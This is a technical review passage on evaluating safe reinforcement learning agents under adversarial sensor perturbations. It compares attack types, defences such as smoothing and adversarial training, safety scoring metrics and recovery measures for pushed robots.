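Car-Run episodes last 200 steps, so a cost of 184 probably means the car was speeding almost from the moment it had accelerated. The maximum-reward attack raised the reward in four of the six tasks. Liu and colleagues point out that operators usually set alarms for poor performance, not unusually good performance, and that a collision may happen without warning. An attack that keeps the reward up could therefore go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

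On Drone-Circle, the maximum-reward attack reduced the reward by 83% instead of increasing it, and an attack that changed the agent's action as much as possible caused about twice as many violations. The maximum-reward attack relies on the critic's predictions, which may be poor in states the drone rarely encountered in training. Mixing the cost and reward objectives in different proportions did not produce a consistently stronger attack.

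Reward and cost can also rise together in teams of agents. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) falsified the observations of only some agents in a team. In a simulated hand-manipulation task with six agents, attacking three of them raised one algorithm's cost from 0 to 21.4 and its reward slightly, from 619 to 627. They ran the attack with either cost or reward as its objective. The cost version was stronger in 9 of 12 conditions on the hand task, but the reward version was strongest against all four algorithms on a running task.

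Their results also include a case where the choice of objective hardly affected safety. With three agents attacked under the MACPO algorithm, random noise raised the cost from 66 to 129, and their strongest attack raised it to 130. The main difference was that only the noise lowered the reward.

### What the adversary needs to know

To use the three objectives above, an adversary must be able to inspect the agent. Other attacks require less access. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguished an adversary with access to the original training environment from one that can send inputs to the policy and see its outputs. The table simplifies a fuller comparison by Fan and colleagues. Gradients here are the rates at which the policy's output changes with each input.

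| Attack | What the adversary needs, besides a way to alter readings |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Nothing |
| Largest action change | The policy's gradients |
| Maximum cost or maximum reward | The policy's gradients and its critics |
| Attack guided by a formal safety rule | The policy's gradients and the written rule |
| Attack through a substitute model | The policy's answers to chosen inputs |
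| Attack learned from recordings | Recordings of safe behaviour and a matching task environment |

Fan and colleagues developed the last of these. The adversary uses 20 recorded episodes of a controller doing the task safely, along with its own practice in a simulator, to learn a stand-in policy, a model of how observations change, and a score for how far a state departs from safe behaviour. It plans false readings against the stand-in and applies them to the real controller. It never sees the controller's network or sends it trial inputs, so hiding the network does not prevent the attack. It does still have to read and alter every component of the observation at every step.

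### Attacking a controller without seeing inside it

Fan and colleagues tested one controller in each of five environments, with three disturbance sizes per environment and 50 episodes per condition. Four environments are car and drone versions of the Run and Circle tasks, with controllers released by Liu and colleagues. The fifth is a map in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where only steps above a speed limit add to the cost.

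The attack caused a higher safety cost than every baseline with equal access in 12 of the 15 conditions. These baselines are all forms of random noise, which makes them a fairly weak comparison. Random noise caused a higher cost in the other three conditions, which were at the smaller disturbance sizes on the two Run tasks. In 7 of the 12 conditions, the attack also did more harm than both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the controller's own critics. At the largest disturbance, average cost rose from 0.1 to 257 on Car-Run, from 1.1 to 125 on Car-Circle, and from 0.01 to 12 on MetaDrive.

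The attack worked about as well when Fan and colleagues used recordings of a different controller doing the same task. The median cost was 1.03 times the median with the target controller's own recordings. Keeping one controller's logs secret therefore gives little protection if logs of a similar one are public.

Reward was again a poor measure of how serious an attack was. On MetaDrive, it stayed within 4% of its undisturbed value of 256.5 at every disturbance size. On Drone-Run, the smallest disturbance lowered reward the most, from 1,137 to 829, with a cost of 9. The largest lowered it only to 964, with a cost of 256.

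Fan and colleagues also ran the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. They altered the robot's measured speed and turning rate and the numbers that an encoder network extracts from the camera image, so the experiment represents a compromised computer rather than interference with the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked runs, but in none of the 5 runs with random noise of the same maximum size and none of the 20 undisturbed runs.

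A maximum-cost attack that used the robot's own critic drove it off the track in 3 of 10 runs. The critic's estimates hardly varied within the disturbance bound, and following them mostly slowed the robot down. An attack that used the policy's gradients to maximise the change in action succeeded in all 5 runs, although the same kind of objective caused almost no violations on Car-Run. The samples are small, but they show that more access does not guarantee a stronger attack, and that the weakest objective on one machine can be among the strongest on another.

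### Which defences helped

Adversarial training exposes the agent to false readings while it learns. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attacks that are too strong make the task impossible to learn, while weak ones add little robustness. Liu and colleagues therefore increase the disturbance gradually. On Car-Circle, their training reduced the cost under the maximum-cost attack from 39 to about 2, but also reduced the reward without disturbances by about 40%.

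The main alternative is smoothing, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020. It penalises the policy during training for acting differently on the true and false readings. Liu and colleagues found that it did not work well for safety. On Car-Circle, smoothed agents had costs of 91 to 126 under the maximum-cost attack, which were higher than the undefended agent's.

Fan and colleagues tested the same families of defended agents against their own attack and found nearly the reverse. These are the average costs at a disturbance size of 0.10:

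| Defence | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Training with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Adversarial training, maximum reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial training, maximum cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Smoothing, largest action change | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothing, maximum cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, maximum reward | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

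Smoothing lowered the cost in every case, while adversarial training made the drone less safe on Drone-Run. One probable reason for the disagreement is that the disturbance of 0.10 is twice as large as the one Liu and colleagues list for training on the car tasks and four times as large as the one for the drones. Another is that the adversarially trained agents were trained against critic-based attacks but tested against a different kind. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained agent per defence and task, so differences between training runs may explain part of the disagreement.

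Smoothing sometimes made agents safer but worse at the task. On Drone-Run, the undisturbed reward fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded one smoothed agent because it earned almost no reward. Even the safest Car-Circle agent was less safe against an adversary with access to the policy's gradients. Its cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5, still far below the undefended agent's 96.8.

Leaving a safety margin also helped. Cars trained on Car-Run with another algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned 7 to 15% less reward than the standard agent. They had no violations at disturbance sizes up to 0.10, and at 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard agent. By contrast, contaminating the recordings before release gave erratic results. On Drone-Run, the cost under attack ranged from 0.16 to 25 times its level with clean recordings.

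### Consequences for a test

A cost measured under attack means little unless the evaluation states what the adversary can inspect, what it learned from, and which readings it can alter. Both main studies let the adversary alter every component of the observation, which suits a compromised computer but is too generous for an attacker who can only jam a GPS signal. Developers testing their own agent have its gradients and critics and should use them in the attack. An attack learned from recordings is also worth adding, because on the wheeled robot it did far more harm than the critic-based one.

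The test also needs several attack objectives, because the most harmful one can differ between tasks. Among those Liu and colleagues compared, maximizing reward was the most harmful on Ant-Run, while maximizing the change in the agent's action was the most harmful on Drone-Circle. Running only the maximum-reward attack on Drone-Circle would have given a cost of 20 instead of 42. For each agent, the highest cost across the objectives is more informative than the cost under a single objective chosen in advance.

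Testers must calculate that cost from the true state. In the example at the start of this section, a program that checked the speed limit using the falsified sensor would record no violations. As a defence, Zhu and colleagues suggest monitoring safety cost alongside reward while the agents are running. This could catch the attacks that leave reward unchanged, but only if the monitor has a source of information that the adversary cannot alter.

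Mathematical guarantees about reward do not ensure safety. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) calculates a minimum performance that an agent will maintain under any false readings within a total bound, where performance means reward with a penalty for variation. An attack that makes a car speed and earn more reward can satisfy this guarantee. In principle, the same mathematics could treat safety cost as negative reward and so give the upper limit on cost that a safety test needs.

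## Scores for staying safe during an episode

The same ten test episodes can give a safety score of 95% or 50%, depending on whether the tester averages how long the agent stayed safe or counts the episodes without a violation. The common scores measure different things, so an attack can look mild by one and severe by another.

A test has $N$ episodes of at most $T_{\max}$ steps. Episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and has a total safety cost of $C_i$. $F_i$ is the number of steps before the episode's first violation, or $T_{\max}$ if it has none. The budget is $d$, and $C_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq C_{(N)}$ are the episode costs in ascending order. For the intervention rate, $a_{i,t}$ is the safety filter's input action and $\tilde a_{i,t}$ is its output action.

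| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-episode rate | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i = 0]$ | How often does the agent get through an episode with no violation? |
| Survival fraction | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i / T_{\max}$ | How long does it stay safe, on average? |
| Mean episode cost | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$ | How much unsafe behaviour does an episode contain? |
| Share within budget | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i \leq d]$ | How often is the total acceptable? |
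| Pooled cost per step | $\sum_i C_i \,/ \sum_i T_i$ | How dense are violations while the agent is running? |
| Tail cost (worst 10%) | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=N-k+1}^{N} C_{(i)}$, with $k = N/10$ | How bad are the bad episodes? |
| Intervention rate | $\sum_{i,t} \mathbf{1}[\tilde a_{i,t} \neq a_{i,t}] \,/ \sum_i T_i$ | How much does safety depend on the filter? |

### Clean episodes and survival

Suppose five of ten 100-step episodes finish without a collision and the other five end in a collision after 90 steps. The survival fraction is $(5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.9)/10 = 95\%$, and the safe-episode rate is 50%. Calling this robot 95% safe would be misleading, because it crashes in half of its episodes.

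These two scores can also rank agents in opposite orders. In 100-step episodes, an agent that crashes after 90 steps every time has a survival fraction of 90% and a safe-episode rate of zero. An agent that completes eight of ten episodes safely and crashes after 10 steps in the other two has a lower survival fraction, 82%, but a safe-episode rate of 80%.

An episode without a violation adds 1 to both sums, while an episode with a violation adds nothing to the safe-episode sum and up to almost 1 to the survival sum. The survival fraction is therefore never below the safe-episode rate, and it can be far above it. AdvEx-RL's survival fraction under attack was just over 75%, but every episode could still have had a violation if the violations came late enough.

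Both scores depend on the length of the episode. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, it completes about 90% of 100-step episodes safely and has a survival fraction of 95%. In 1,000-step episodes, the same agent scores about 37% and 63%. Scores from two papers are comparable only if their episodes have the same length.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) calls the safe-episode rate the safety probability, and *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) reports its complement, the violation rate, over 100 episodes. The main weakness of the safe-episode rate is that it treats all violations alike. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, notes that the violation rate does not separate a single brief lapse from a sustained or repeated one. For example, if every episode already has one unsafe step and an attack raises that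 to 500, the safe-episode rate stays at zero.

### Safety(%) and Success-Safety(%)

Rahman and colleagues score AdvEx-RL and its baselines with two formulas. For an episode $\tau$,

$$\text{Safety}(\%) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{F(\tau)}{T_{\max}} \times 100 & \text{if } C(s_t) > 0 \text{ for some state } s_t \text{ in } \tau \\[2mm] 100 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the number of steps before a violation ends the episode. The average over test episodes is the survival fraction as a percentage. An episode can end in three ways: the agent reaches its goal safely, it violates a constraint, or it runs out of time. Reaching the goal and running out of time both score 100, so Safety(%) does not depend on whether the agent did its task.

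Safety(%) also favours slow agents. Suppose two robots drive straight at the same obstacle 20 metres away, with a limit of 100 steps. One moves a metre per step, hits the obstacle after 20 steps and scores 20. The other moves a quarter of a metre per step, hits it after 80 steps and scores 80, although it is no better at avoiding the obstacle. For the same reason, an attack that slows an agent down before it crashes will look less harmful.

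The second formula adds progress towards the goal $G$:

$$\text{Success-Safety}(\%) = \frac{D(s_t, G) - D_{\max}}{D_{\min} - D_{\max}} \times \text{Safety}(\%).$$

Here $D(s_t, G)$ is the straight-line distance to the goal when the episode ends, $D_{\max}$ is the largest possible distance, and $D_{\min}$ is the distance at which the agent counts as having arrived. The fraction is 0 at $D_{\max}$ and 1 at $D_{\min}$.

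This corrects the most obvious flaw in Safety(%), because an agent that stays far from its goal now gets a low score. But the agent still gets some credit for where it starts. With $D_{\max} = 10$ metres and $D_{\min} = 1$ metre, a robot that starts 8 metres from the goal and never moves scores 22. In a maze, a robot stuck behind a wall 2 metres from the goal scores 89, no matter how long the route around the wall is.

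Multiplying progress by safety also makes it impossible to tell which of them was low. With the same distances, all three of these agents score 50:

- One never has a violation but always stops 5.5 metres from its goal, so its progress is 0.5 and its Safety(%) is 100.
- One always crashes a metre from the goal when half the time has passed, so its progress is 1 and its Safety(%) is 50.
- One reaches the goal safely in half its episodes and crashes at once in the rest.

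An operator might accept the first of these agents and would have to reject the other two. The same problem affects comparisons under attack. If Success-Safety(%) falls from 90 to 60, the attack may have caused crashes, or it may only have kept the agent from reaching its goal.

Rahman and colleagues report a minimum Safety(%) of over 75% and a Success-Safety(%) of over 80%. Progress should not exceed 1, so Success-Safety(%) should not exceed Safety(%) in the same test. The two figures therefore probably summarise different sets of tests, which makes it hard to tell how much progress the agent made.

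### Total cost, cost per step and episodes that end early

The total cost includes repeated violations, which the safe-episode rate ignores, but the average total does not show how many episodes were clean. On a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, Wagner and colleagues measured nearly equal average costs for two standard algorithms, 6.5 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.3 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Their safe-episode rates were 57% and 33%. (Both rates varied so much between training seeds that they say little about which algorithm is safer.)

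Total cost is misleading when an attack shortens the episode. Suppose one attack produces a cost of 100 over 1,000 steps, and another produces a cost of 25 before the agent crashes at step 50, ending the episode. The second attack has a quarter of the total cost because the crash left no time for more to accumulate, but its violation rate is five times as high (0.5 per step against 0.1).

In the Drone-Circle experiments by Fan and colleagues, the average total cost under attack rose from 27 at a disturbance size of 0.01 to 55 at 0.05, then fell to 43 at 0.10. Judged by total cost alone, the attack at 0.10 was less harmful than the one at 0.05. But the cost per step rose from 0.092 at the smallest size to 0.264 at 0.20, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Fan and colleagues therefore report the pooled cost per step and the termination rate whenever episode lengths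 change.

The termination rate is essential in environments that assign no cost to a crash. In the MetaDrive task, only speeding has a cost, and a collision or leaving the road just ends the episode. An attack that steered the car off the road before it could speed would therefore result in zero total cost and zero cost per step. Evaluations should also break terminations down by cause, because an episode that ends early at the goal is a success.

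Fan and colleagues instead counted every step remaining in the episode after their wheeled robot left the track as a violation. The average cost was 65% of the 300 steps under their attack, compared with 9% without it. Under the same rule, the attack in the example above whose episode ended at step 50 would have a cost of $25 + 950 = 975$ and would rank as by far the worse of the two. The rule works well when leaving the track is the main danger, but the score then mostly reflects how early the episode ended.

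In some tests, the first violation ends the episode. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a study of automated driving, ends an episode at the first collision or road exit, so each episode's cost is either 0 or 1. The mean cost is then one minus the safe-episode rate and adds no information. The study also reports the cost per step and the number of steps survived, up to 400. The ten-episode example at the start of this section has 5 crashes in 950 steps, or one every 190 steps.

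A cost per step can be averaged over episodes or over the pooled steps of all episodes. Zhang and colleagues define it for each episode, as the number of unsafe steps divided by the episode's length. Averaging this value over the two attacked episodes above gives $(0.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.3$, whereas pooling their steps gives $125/1050 \approx 0.12$. Pooling gives more weight to long episodes, which are usually the safer ones when violations end an episode. Either average is defensible, but readers need to know which one a paper used.

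A small rate can still mean many violations. On a navigation task, the safest method Zhang and colleagues tested had a cost rate of 1.5%, which would be 15 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode.

### Budgets, bad episodes and the worst case

If the agent has a cost budget, the share of episodes that stay within it is a stricter test than whether the mean cost does. Chen and colleagues used this share for the drawer-opening robots described earlier, and it distinguished two controllers with identical task scores. Like any measure based on a budget, it is poorly suited to accidents. For example, an agent that collides 20 times in every episode would score 100% on a budget of 25 collisions.

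The share within budget does not show how far the other episodes went over. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds the average excess among the $N_v$ episodes that exceeded the budget:

$$\frac{1}{N_v}\sum_{i:\, C_i > d} (C_i - d).$$

The average excess among episodes that exceed the budget can get worse when the agent improves. Suppose that, out of 100 episodes, 10 exceed the budget by 5 and another 10 exceed it by 45, for an average excess of 25. If further training removes only the milder violations, the average rises to 45, although the agent is now safer. The average excess should therefore be reported with the share of episodes that stay within budget.

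The tail cost, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost over a fixed fraction of episodes, those with the highest costs. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) call a policy tail-safe if its tail cost is within the budget. They give the example of a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but its tail cost is 100, so it is not tail-safe.

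One study tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, running 100 episodes per trained agent without disturbance. None of the results was tail-safe, and the average tail cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In one case, the CPO algorithm's mean cost of 19 was within the budget, but its tail cost was 139.

In one of Tetteh and Fleming's later results, a mean cost within budget hid a small share of very bad episodes. On a task in which a robot has to push a box, their own method had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost, the average over the worst 10% of episodes, of 204. Because costs are never negative, the tail cost cannot be more than ten times the mean, and these figures are at that limit apart from rounding. Practically all the cost must therefore have come from the worst 10% of episodes, where the average was eight times the budget. The other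 90% or so were within budget and almost free of violations. The agent had also learned almost nothing about the task, with an average return of −0.1.

An attack can produce the same pattern if it works only from certain starting positions. Individual episodes may exceed the budget even when a policy is tail-safe. If nine of the ten worst episodes each have a cost of 10 and the other has a cost of 150, the tail cost is 24, which is within a budget of 25.

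The worst single episode is the more relevant figure for a failure that must never happen. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each method on 10,000 episodes, 1,000 for each of ten training seeds. It reports the safe-episode rate, the largest violation in any episode, and the lowest safe-episode rate of any seed. The lowest rate matters because if nine seeds score 100% and one scores 50%, the average is 95%, but a company that deploys the agent from the tenth seed gets one that is safe in only 50% of episodes. The largest violation tends to grow with the number of episodes, so it is only comparable between tests with the same number of episodes.

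### How often the filter intervenes

If the agent has a safety filter, the scores above measure the policy and filter together. The intervention rate shows how much the agent relies on the filter. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines it as the probability that the policy proposes an action outside the filter's safe set, in the states that the filtered agent visits. It treats a high rate as a sign that the policy and filter are poorly matched.

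A rising intervention rate can be an early warning. In the simulated control tasks from the first section, for example, the rate rose even though no episode became unsafe.

A low intervention rate can mean that the policy is proposing safe actions or that the filter is failing to recognise unsafe ones. For example, if a filter is designed for a 1,000-kilogram vehicle but the vehicle weighs 1,500 kilograms, the filter may allow braking that starts too late. Falsified sensor readings can have the same effect. The intervention rate is therefore evidence of safety only when considered alongside violations measured from the true state.

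The rate also doesn't measure how large each correction is. A filter that adjusts the steering by a tenth of a degree at every step has an intervention rate of 100%, and so does one that overrides the agent completely. The average size of the correction, $\|\tilde a_{i,t} - a_{i,t}\|$, distinguishes the two.

When an adversary replaces actions before the filter checks them, the intervention rate includes interventions on the adversary's actions. At an attack rate of 50%, a filter that rejected all the adversary's actions and none of the agent's would intervene on 50% of steps, which would be a good result. To avoid confusion, testers can count interventions on the agent's actions and on the adversary's separately.

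### Safety and task success

Safety scores alone can favour an agent that fails at its task. In most tests, a robot that never moves will have a perfect safe-episode rate, perfect survival and zero cost. Real results can come close to this. On a simulated navigation task with many hazards, Wagner and colleagues measured the highest safe-episode rate, 88%, for an algorithm called C-TRPO, but it was failing at the task, with an average reward of −2.5. Their own method had an average reward of 2.4 but a safe-episode rate of only 68%, so neither is an obvious choice for deployment.

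Success and safety give each episode one of four outcomes. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, report them for robot arms that follow written instructions in 97 simulated tasks, each with a built-in hazard. In one task, the robot must move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. With $S_i = 1$ for a completed task and $V_i = 1$ for a violation, the rates of safe and unsafe success are

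$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i(1 - V_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i V_i.$$

There was no adversary in these tests. Averaged over four robot policies, the outcomes were:

| | No violation | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| Task not completed | 20.5% | 45.8% |

About 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. The robot failed at its task in two-thirds of the runs without a violation, so the 30% safe-episode rate overstates how often the robots worked safely. GR00T, the policy with the fewest violations on one group of tasks, completed only 11% of tasks overall. Luo and colleagues suggest that it may have had few violations partly because it rarely reached the dangerous stage.

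A drop in unsafe success can also be misleading. When the instructions described the hazard explicitly, unsafe successes fell from 23.9% to 16.1% of runs, mainly because the robots had become worse at the task. Safe successes also fell, from 9.8% to 5.9%, and violations became slightly more common overall.

The rate of safe success cannot be calculated from separate rates of task success and collision, because they do not show how many successful episodes included a collision. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports all three rates. In its test with a stationary hazard, two of the controllers completed the task in 60.4% and 60.3% of episodes, but completed it without a collision in 34.6% and 52.4%.

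Wagner and colleagues combine the two aims in a "safe reward", the average return after setting the return of every episode with a violation to zero. It works well when returns are positive, but when they are negative, a violation improves the score because zero is higher than any negative return. On the navigation task above, the CPO algorithm had an average return of −1.5 and a safe reward of −1.3. The safe reward was higher only because the 14% of episodes with a violation counted as zero.

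*SafeManip* also measures coverage, which is how often the robot got far enough for a safety rule to apply. For instance, a rule about releasing objects gently is tested only if the robot picks something up. Coverage is especially useful under attack, because an adversary can lower the violation rate by making the robot stall near its starting point.

### Levels and drops

A score under attack is hard to interpret without the nominal score of the same agent. The level is the score under attack, and the drop is the difference from the nominal score. (For costs, this is an increase, and Fan and colleagues use it as their measure of how far an attack degrades safety.)

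Levels and drops can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose agent A completes 99% of nominal episodes safely and 80% under attack, while agent B completes 70% and 65%. A has the better level under attack, but its drop is 19 percentage points, compared with 5 for B. A is the safer choice for deployment under such an attack. The drop is more useful for measuring the attack's effect, since most of B's failures under attack would have happened without it.

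A small drop does not by itself show that an agent is safe. An agent that violates its constraints in every nominal episode cannot score worse on this measure, so its drop is zero.

Ratios are a third option, and they work better for task performance than for safety. Chen and colleagues report a robot policy's performance under disturbance as a share of its nominal performance, which is easy to interpret because the nominal value is large. A safe agent's nominal cost is close to zero, so the ratio of cost under disturbance to nominal cost can be very large or undefined. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the largest attack multiplied the cost by about 1,200 on MetaDrive and by 110 on Car-Circle, even though it added ten times as much cost on Car-Circle. On Drone-Run, the nominal cost was zero, so the ratio is undefined.

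### A minimum set of scores

A usable report gives these figures for the nominal test and again for each attack:

- the safe-episode rate
- the mean episode cost and the pooled cost per step, with the share of episodes that ended early and the reasons
- the tail cost and, if there is a budget, the share of episodes within it
- the rate of task success and the rate of safe success
- for an agent with a filter, the intervention rate, split between the agent's own actions and the adversary's if both pass through the filter.

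The survival fraction is reasonable to add when the time of the first failure matters, but never without the safe-episode rate. Products such as Success-Safety(%) add little when both factors are available.

Publishing a short record of every episode is better still. Each record should give the episode's total cost, its length, the step of the first violation, the reason it ended, whether the agent completed the task, and the number of filter interventions. Anyone can then calculate all the scores in the table at the start of this section, including for budgets other than the one the testers chose.

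## Measuring recovery after a push

Recovery scores cover the time between a push and the return to safe operation. The scores in the previous section don't capture this period, so a walking robot that staggers for two seconds after a push and then walks on gets the same clean record as one that hardly moved. Recovery scores are easy to misread because the agent with the higher recovery rate can also fail more often.

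### Two meanings of recovery

Papers use "recovery" both for turning back from danger before any violation, as when a robot staggers but stays upright, and for returning to safety after one, as when a robot falls and gets up. In *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026), for example, a real two-legged robot fell over after a kick, stood up and moved on. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated humanoid stood up from squatting, kneeling, sitting or lying in 93.4% of 10,000 trials, taking 5 seconds on average. That figure does not measure how often the robot falls.

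The same behaviour can count as a recovery in one test and a failure in another. The humanoid that stood up reliably also braced with its hands after pushes of 300 newtons or more, then returned to standing. In *Hold Before You Step*, Kim, Kim and Park (2026) tested a conventional, unlearned balance controller on a humanoid and counted a run as failed if anything except the feet, including a hand, touched the ground.

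If the simulator ends the episode when a violation occurs, as in AdvEx-RL's navigation tasks, a test can measure only whether the agent turns back before committing one.

### The danger zone

Learned danger zones come from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020), a method designed to limit violations during learning. Earlier methods with a similar structure needed approximate knowledge of the system's physics or a precise description of the constraints. Recovery RL instead trains a critic on recorded examples of violations. Like xSRL's critic, it estimates the future safety cost under the agent's own policy. When the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, a separate recovery policy takes over to lower it.

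This zone works as a trigger for a safety filter, but it is a poor basis for comparing agents because it depends on the agent's own policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the problem to a learner driver who has left a narrow road several times and concludes that all narrow roads are dangerous. Similarly, a critic trained on a clumsy policy marks too large a zone. The agent will often enter this zone when it is in little danger, and most of these entries will count as easy recoveries.

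For a fair comparison, the zone must be the same for all agents and calculated from the true state. It can be all states with $0 \leq g(s) < m$, where $g$ is the safety margin from the section on learned disturbances and $m$ is fixed. If a walking robot counts as fallen beyond 45 degrees of tilt, the zone might be a tilt of 20 to 45 degrees.

### Recovery rate, time and cost

An agent that enters the danger zone at step $t_0$ recovers if it begins a run of $K$ consecutive steps outside the zone at some step $\tau \leq t_0 + W$, with no violation from $t_0$ to the end of that run. $W$ is the time limit and $K$ is the hold time. For a return after a violation, $t_0$ is the first step of the violation, and the agent must spend $K$ consecutive steps outside both the failure set and the danger zone.

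If the agent recovers from $r$ of $n$ entries, and $\tau$ is the earliest step that qualifies, then

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{r}{n}, \qquad \text{recovery time} = \tau - t_0, \qquad \text{cost on the way} = \sum_{t=t_0}^{\tau-1} c_t.$$

The cost on the way is mainly useful after a violation. Before one it is zero, unless the environment also charges for near misses.

The hold time prevents a brief exit from counting as a recovery. For example, suppose a robot runs at 50 steps per second, with a time limit of 150 steps and a hold time of 25 steps. It enters the zone at step 100, leaves at 130, re-enters at 140 and leaves for good at 190. Its recovery time is 90 steps, because the exit at step 130 lasted only 10 steps, which is shorter than the hold time. Kim and colleagues require their humanoid to stand almost still for the last half second of the run. *GTAGym* (2026), a benchmark for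 agents that play video games, requires either a completed task or two consecutive steps of renewed progress within ten decisions of an error.

Small changes to these rules can alter a study's conclusions. Kim and colleagues first stopped any run in which the robot tilted by more than 0.35 radians (20 degrees), but this also stopped runs in which the robot was standing and lifting its arms. They raised the limit to 1.0 radian and rescored all 4,372 runs. Rescoring changed 40 runs to recovered and 22 to failed, which reversed two of the study's pre-registered decisions.

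### Episodes that end before recovery

If an episode ends in a violation, the agent failed to recover in time. If time runs out before either a recovery or a violation, the outcome is unknown. *GTAGym* counts these timeouts as not recovered, so its overall recovery rate of 31.7% (179 of 565 errors) is a lower bound. *P-BFM* (2026), which tests a learned humanoid controller, also counts a trial as failed if the robot resets or the observation period is incomplete.

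If an agent recovers from 60 of 100 entries, fails in 25 and runs out of time in 15, its true recovery rate is between 60% and 75%, and a report can give both figures. It is better to push early enough that at least $W + K$ steps remain.

Recovery times also need a rule for counting failures. Suppose one agent recovers from 90% of entries in 2 seconds each, and another recovers from 50% in 1 second each. Averaging only the recoveries makes the second agent look twice as fast. If each failure counts as the full time limit, say 5 seconds, the first agent has the shorter average, 2.3 seconds compared with 3.0.

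Another option is to compare two agents only on pushes from which both recovered. Kim and colleagues did this when counting the steps their robot took to regain its balance, because failed runs ended at different times. Their controller took 34 steps and the baseline took 89. The method is fair to both controllers, but it leaves out the hardest pushes.

### The push-and-release test

In a push-and-release test, an adversary drives the agent into danger and then returns control to it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran an early version in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* to evaluate ACS, a method that corrects unsafe actions. A simulated robot arm had to reach a button on a table without hitting a cylinder that represented a person. The researchers trained an adversary to steer the arm towards states with a higher safety cost. In each 1,000-step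 episode, the agent and the adversary took turns of 100 steps, and the researchers tracked the cost after each handover.

ACS quickly brought the cost back to 0 whenever it regained control, even from the worst states, where the cost was 1. USL, an earlier method that also corrects actions, did not fully recover before the adversary's next turn. The other methods kept deteriorating.

The adversary controls half the steps, as it does at a 50% attack rate, but taking turns makes the test much more informative about recovery because the agent always controls 100 steps in a row. If each action had an independent 50% chance of replacement, the agent would rarely control more than a few consecutive steps.

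The published results are cost curves and do not include a recovery rate or recovery time. Each episode also contains only four or five chances to recover, depending on whether the agent or the adversary starts. These chances are not independent, because the adversary starts its next turn with an advantage if the agent has not yet recovered. Returning the arm to a safe state before every push would remove this effect.

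The study does use the term "recovery rate", but for the expected change in the probability of staying safe, $\Psi$, from one step to the next. ACS requires

$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi(s_{t+1})] - \Psi(s_t) \geq -F\big(\Psi(s_t) - (1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated risk and $F$ is a concave function with $F(q) \leq q$. The experiments use $\alpha = 0.2$. In a state with $\Psi = 0.5$, the right-hand side is at least 0.3, so the next action must raise the expected probability to at least 0.8. This is a rule for choosing actions, and it does not give the share of pushes from which the agent recovers.

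### Recent push tests on legged robots

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) tests a safety filter on a simulated Go2, the four-legged robot from the MAGICS experiments. The filter uses a critic that predicts whether the robot will fail within a fixed number of steps. A push abruptly changes the speed and rotation of the robot's torso by random amounts and shifts its joints. In the tests, these changes could be twice as large as in training. The researchers varied how often pushes occurred, on both flat and uneven ground.

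All three controllers succeeded less often as pushes became more frequent. The new filter had the highest success rate throughout, above that of a filter that looks only one step ahead. The success rate fell most steeply for the controller without a filter, particularly on uneven ground.

The pushes were random, so the results do not show how the filter would perform against adversarial pushes. The results also include only success rates and rewards for whole episodes, not recovery times. A robot that staggers for four seconds after each push gets the same success rate as one that steadies itself in half a second, provided neither falls. When pushes are frequent, the next may arrive before the robot has recovered from the last.

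Kim and colleagues report results for single and successive pushes separately. With a single push, their controller recovered in 50 of 56 runs, compared with 45 for the baseline. With successive pushes, it recovered in only 15 of 24 runs, compared with 17 for the baseline. The difference of two runs could easily be chance, but the controller's advantage on single pushes clearly did not carry over to successive ones.

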